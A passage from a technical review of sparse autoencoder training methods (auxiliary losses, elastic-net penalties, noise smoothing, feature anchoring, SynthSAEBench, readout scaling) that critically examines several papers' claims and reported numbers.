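where e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, α is a small weight, and ê is an attempt to rebuild e from the dead latents with the largest pre-activations. Once a latent has become useful for reducing the error, it can start to win places in the ordinary code. The extra term vanishes when no latents are dead, so it helps the search without changing what a fully working dictionary is trained to do. The target matters here. Tang and colleagues write the term with x in place of e, which would instead train dead latents to copy what the live ones already do.

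Gao and colleagues used this loss and also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Together, these changes led to the low share of dead latents in their GPT-4 dictionary, mentioned earlier, but that result doesn't show how much each contributed. Dead latents also made reconstruction substantially worse, which is good evidence that training without these changes had not reached the lowest loss its dictionary could achieve.

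GBA, the method with a recovery guarantee described earlier, deals with the same problem by raising the biases of latents that almost never fire.

### Elastic-net penalties

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, blame dead latents on the ℓ1 penalty. When many columns overlap, a slight change in the activation can change the best ℓ1 code a great deal, and they argue that a one-pass encoder cannot learn to follow it. Their adaptive elastic-net SAE uses the loss

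L = ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁(w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ) + λ₂‖z‖².

For a fixed dictionary D, the squared penalty makes the best code unique and limits how abruptly that code can change. The full problem remains non-convex because training has to find D and the codes together.

The weights wᵢ adapt during training. Each one is roughly

wᵢ = √(reference activity / average activity of latent i),

kept between 0.01 and 10, where the reference is the average over the most active 5% of latents. A latent four times as active as the reference gets a weight of ½, and one a quarter as active gets a weight of 2. The most active latents therefore pay the lowest penalty, which reduces shrinkage. In discussing their results, Chaudhry and colleagues state the reverse, that the method penalizes highly active latents more strongly and so brings neglected ones into use. By their own formula, the weights should make it harder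 for a rare latent to survive, and they phase the weights in after a warm-up period for this reason.

The squared penalty is a more likely cause of any improvement. The penalty is 4λ₂ when one latent represents a feature of strength 2, but only 2λ₂ when two latents with the same column share it equally. This favors keeping more latents in use, though the extra latents could be duplicates. The squared penalty can't revive a dead latent, because its slope is also zero when the latent's activation is zero.

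The table compares the method with TopK on two language models.

| Model | Active latents, about | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
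| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

In the first Llama row, the elastic-net SAE had almost four times as many working latents as TopK but explained less than half as much variance. It is hard to call that a better solution without knowing what the extra latents represent, and Chaudhry and colleagues did not test interpretability.

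The TopK baseline also had no auxiliary loss or resampling. Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead latents in a dictionary more than 100 times as large, although they also trained on about 100 times as many tokens. The experiment shows that an elastic-net penalty can reduce dead latents compared with TopK alone, but not that anyone already using an auxiliary loss should switch.

### Smoothing the loss with noise

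*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the code random during training to avoid local minima. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation σᵢ, draws zᵢ from the normal distribution with those values, and passes (1 − σᵢ)zᵢ to the decoder. The loss penalizes reconstruction error and any difference between each latent's distribution and a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

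When the decoder does not need a latent, σᵢ moves toward 1, and the factor 1 − σᵢ then blocks the latent's noise from the decoder. When the decoder does need it, σᵢ stays small and the latent's value passes through almost unchanged. The loss is an average over many random codes, so it can be smoother than the loss of any single code, and some local minima disappear.

Lu and colleagues prove this for a very simple case. There are as many latents as dimensions, the decoder directions are perpendicular and already known, the encoder can produce any code, and the loss is computed on a single activation. Only the lengths of the decoder columns are left to learn. The random model's loss then has one minimum, apart from changes of sign, whereas an ordinary SAE loss has 2ᵈ local minima for some activations.

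One coordinate is enough to see where the number comes from. Let its value be 1, let w be the length of its column, and take the ordinary loss

(1 − wz)² + 0.2|z| + 0.1w².

The last term is a penalty on the decoder weights, which stops training from making z tiny and w huge. Suppose the SAE reconstructs the coordinate as t = wz. The cheapest way to do so is w = t^(1/3) and z = t^(2/3), and the loss becomes

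(1 − t)² + 0.3t^(2/3).

This has a local minimum at t = 0, with a loss of 1, and a much better one at t ≈ 0.90, with a loss of about 0.29. The t^(2/3) penalty rises so steeply near zero that a small increase in t from zero raises the penalty more than it lowers the rest of the loss. Each of d perpendicular coordinates can settle at either value independently, so there are 2ᵈ combinations.

If the column instead has a fixed length of one, as in many SAEs, the loss for this coordinate is (1 − z)² + 0.2|z|, which is convex and has a single minimum. With the ℓ1 penalty, the exponential number of minima therefore comes from learning the column lengths. The simplified setting also leaves out the unknown directions, overlapping columns and shared encoder that make a real dictionary hard to learn. The result proves that an SAE loss can have a huge number of spurious minima, but gives little evidence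 of how many affect training in practice.

The experiments are more encouraging. On synthetic data made of three four-dimensional subspaces, the random model used 5, 4 and 4 latents to represent them, while an ℓ1 SAE used 10, 11 and 8. On activations from a small Pythia model, its reconstruction error was 39.5 with an average of 22.5 active latents, compared with 45.1 for a TopK SAE with 30. Lu and colleagues didn't examine what the Pythia latents represent. The lower error could come from avoiding bad minima or from a different way of choosing how many latents to use.

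### Anchoring latents to known features

Tang and colleagues propose ruling out wrong dictionaries by giving the SAE part of the answer. Their method, feature anchoring, assumes that the researcher already knows some feature directions and assigns one latent to each. The loss becomes

L + λ_anchor × L_anchor,

where L_anchor penalizes the assigned latents for departing from the known directions. For an SAE, with distance measured by squared length, this is the sum of

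‖Eᵢ − fᵢ‖² + ‖Dᵢ − fᵢ‖²

over the anchored features. The known directions could come from averaging the activations of labeled examples.

Anchoring a few features does not necessarily determine the others, although Tang and colleagues describe the method as restoring identifiability. In the earlier example, three latents perfectly reconstruct f₁ and f₂ even though each latent is at least 45° from both. If we add a third feature perpendicular to f₁ and f₂, and a fourth latent anchored to it, the SAE still reconstructs every combination of the three features and the anchor penalty is zero, but no latent matches f₁ or f₂. Anchoring can still help because it leaves fewer latents free to represent mixtures of features.

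The main test uses their Linear Representation Bench, the synthetic dataset described earlier, which has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. They start with random feature directions and adjust them until no two have a dot product above 0.1. The SAEs have 16,000 latents, and the anchored versions receive 100 of the true directions. The table shows the share of features that at least one latent closely matches.

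| SAE | Ordinary training | With 100 anchors |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% |
| ReLU | 0% | 0% |

Some of the improvement comes from the features that the researchers supplied as anchors. Ordinary TopK missed 151 features, so about 15 of 100 randomly chosen anchors would be among them. If an anchored latent counts as a match, those 15 make up more than half of the 27 additional features that TopK recovered, and a third of the 46 for BatchTopK. The remaining gain for TopK is about 12 features out of 900, which is small compared with the variation between experiments. In another table with the same stated settings, ordinary TopK recovered 86.7%.

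Choosing a better k improves recovery much more than anchoring does. These SAEs used k = 128 on data with about 10 active features per sample. At k = 32, ordinary TopK already recovered every feature, so anchoring could not improve recovery. At k = 64, anchoring lowered recovery by half a percentage point. The poor solutions at k = 128 therefore seem to come mainly from setting k too high.

### Inconsistent numbers in the anchoring experiments

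The largest reported gains are for ReLU SAEs in an experiment that varied the number of true features. Without anchors, recovery was zero throughout. With 100 anchors, Tang and colleagues report:

| True features | Recovered | Average cosine with the best-matching latent | Highest recovery this average allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100% | 0.436 | 46% |
| 900 | 98.9% | 0.345 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 85.5% | 0.292 | 31% |
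| 1,100 | 58.1% | 0.258 | 27% |
| 1,400 | 8.6% | 0.207 | 22% |

The last column follows from the threshold. If a feature counts as recovered only when its best match has a cosine above 0.95, 100% recovery requires an average above 0.95. An average of 0.436 allows at most 46% recovery (0.436/0.95), even if every other feature has a cosine of zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raises this limit only to 48%. The reported recovery rate and average cosine therefore can't both be right as described. The result for 1,000 features also conflicts with the 0% in the previous table, which appears to use the same settings. At 1,400 features, 8.6% is 120 features, and the anchors may account for 100 of them.

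Another experiment varied how often features occur, using values of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. These must be the probabilities that a feature is active, because the results at 0.01 are the same as those for the standard benchmark, in which features are inactive 99% of the time. Tang and colleagues define them as the probabilities that a feature is inactive, and conclude that anchoring helps most when many features occur together. The corrected definition reverses that conclusion. The largest gain from anchoring in that experiment, JumpReLU's rise from 11.8% to 74.8% recovery, was on the sparsest data, with about five active features per sample.

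The correction also helps explain the TopK results. Ordinary TopK recovered 98.8% of features at 0.1, where about 100 are active and k = 128 is close to the right value. It did worse at 0.005 and 0.01, where k is far too high.

Tang and colleagues also tested anchoring on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Anchored latents responded to African grey parrots, American black bears and digital clocks, whereas one unanchored latent responded to dishwashers, file cabinets and chests, and another to slot machines, scoreboards and televisions. These unanchored latents may be general features for boxes and screens rather than polysemantic ones. The quantitative test compared latents with the average activation of each image class, which is the same kind of direction that the anchors supply, so anchored SAEs score higher for reproducing the classes the researchers chose.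 There is no corresponding test on a language model.

### A more realistic synthetic benchmark

Features in the Linear Representation Bench are independent and equally common, and the SAE has many more latents than it needs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) differs on all three points. Its dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with frequencies from 40% down to 0.05%. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. There are also other correlations between features across the dataset. About 34 features are active per sample, and the recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents.

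No design recovered the features cleanly. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88 when each latent was treated as a detector for its closest feature. Logistic regression probes on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so a linear detector could recover the information. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAE designs and training are the bottleneck, since all the features are linear directions. However, the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, so they may have to mix features even at the lowest loss. Imperfect recovery here therefore does not measure how often training gets stuck in a poor solution.

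Dead latents give better evidence on that point. At an L0 of 15, many latents in BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs seemed dead despite the auxiliary loss. They still fired occasionally, but much too rarely to count as live by the usual standard. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that the SAEs were settling into poor local minima.

Rare firing alone doesn't establish this, because an L0 of 15 is less than half the true number of active features, and a limit that low changes which dictionary has the lowest loss. A change to the auxiliary loss gives better evidence. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves and leave a large error, but the standard auxiliary loss trains the dead latents among them on the much smaller error of the full SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested dictionary its own auxiliary loss, based on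 its own error. This reduced the number of dead latents and produced better SAEs, particularly at low L0. The main loss and sparsity limit were unchanged, so ordinary training had evidently missed a better dictionary that the SAE could have represented.

An SAE can still learn a poor dictionary when all its latents stay alive. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They never had dead latents on this benchmark and gave the best reconstructions of any design, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance while their feature scores fell. The more flexible encoder had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features. Narrowing the gap between one-pass codes and the best codes can therefore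 lead to a worse dictionary.

### Removing the scaling of the model's output layer

The units in which researchers measure error can also lead to poor features. A language model's last layer, the readout, turns the final activation into logits, the scores used to compute next-token probabilities. The readout stretches some directions more than others. If it stretches one direction by 100 and another by 1, an activation error of the same size adds 10,000 times as much squared error in the first direction when an SAE is trained on logits.

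Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, removed the readout's stretching of the activations before training, while keeping all the information that affects the model's choice between outputs. In synthetic data with a 100-to-1 difference in scaling, this raised the average cosine between learned and true directions from 0.506 to 0.913. The synthetic features were sparse directions in the activations before the readout stretched them.

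The advantage reversed when Xiao and Wilson generated the features directly in the stretched space. Training on the stretched data then scored 0.836, and removing the stretching lowered the score to 0.482. Training works better in the space where the features are sparse, but nobody knows in advance which space that is for a language model.

In another experiment, with features generated before the stretching, the loss and the encoder's input both affected which dictionary training found. Ordinary training on stretched inputs scored 0.484. Undoing the stretching only in the loss raised the score to 0.628, and undoing it in the encoder's input as well raised it to 0.818.

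For three small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2-360M, the benefit was limited to reconstructing activations. Removing the scaling improved reconstruction of the unstretched activations in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and sparsity, but worsened reconstruction of the logits in 17. In a test with a small set of output labels, extending training from 60 to 1,000 passes through the data shrank the advantage in explained variance from 0.0198 to 0.0016. In all 18 settings, single unstretched coordinates, used without an SAE, also detected text labels better than the average trained latent chosen in the same way.

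Most SAEs train on hidden activations instead of logits, so they don't have this distortion. For the three language models, the unscaled data are just a rotated copy of the hidden activations, and SAEs trained on either have the same lowest possible reconstruction error. Adam can still follow a different path after a rotation because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The path made little difference to reconstruction here. The average difference in explained variance was at most 0.0124, and in six of the 18 settings, at least one of the three seeds showed a difference in the opposite direction. Xiao and Wilson did not measure whether the two SAEs learned the same features.
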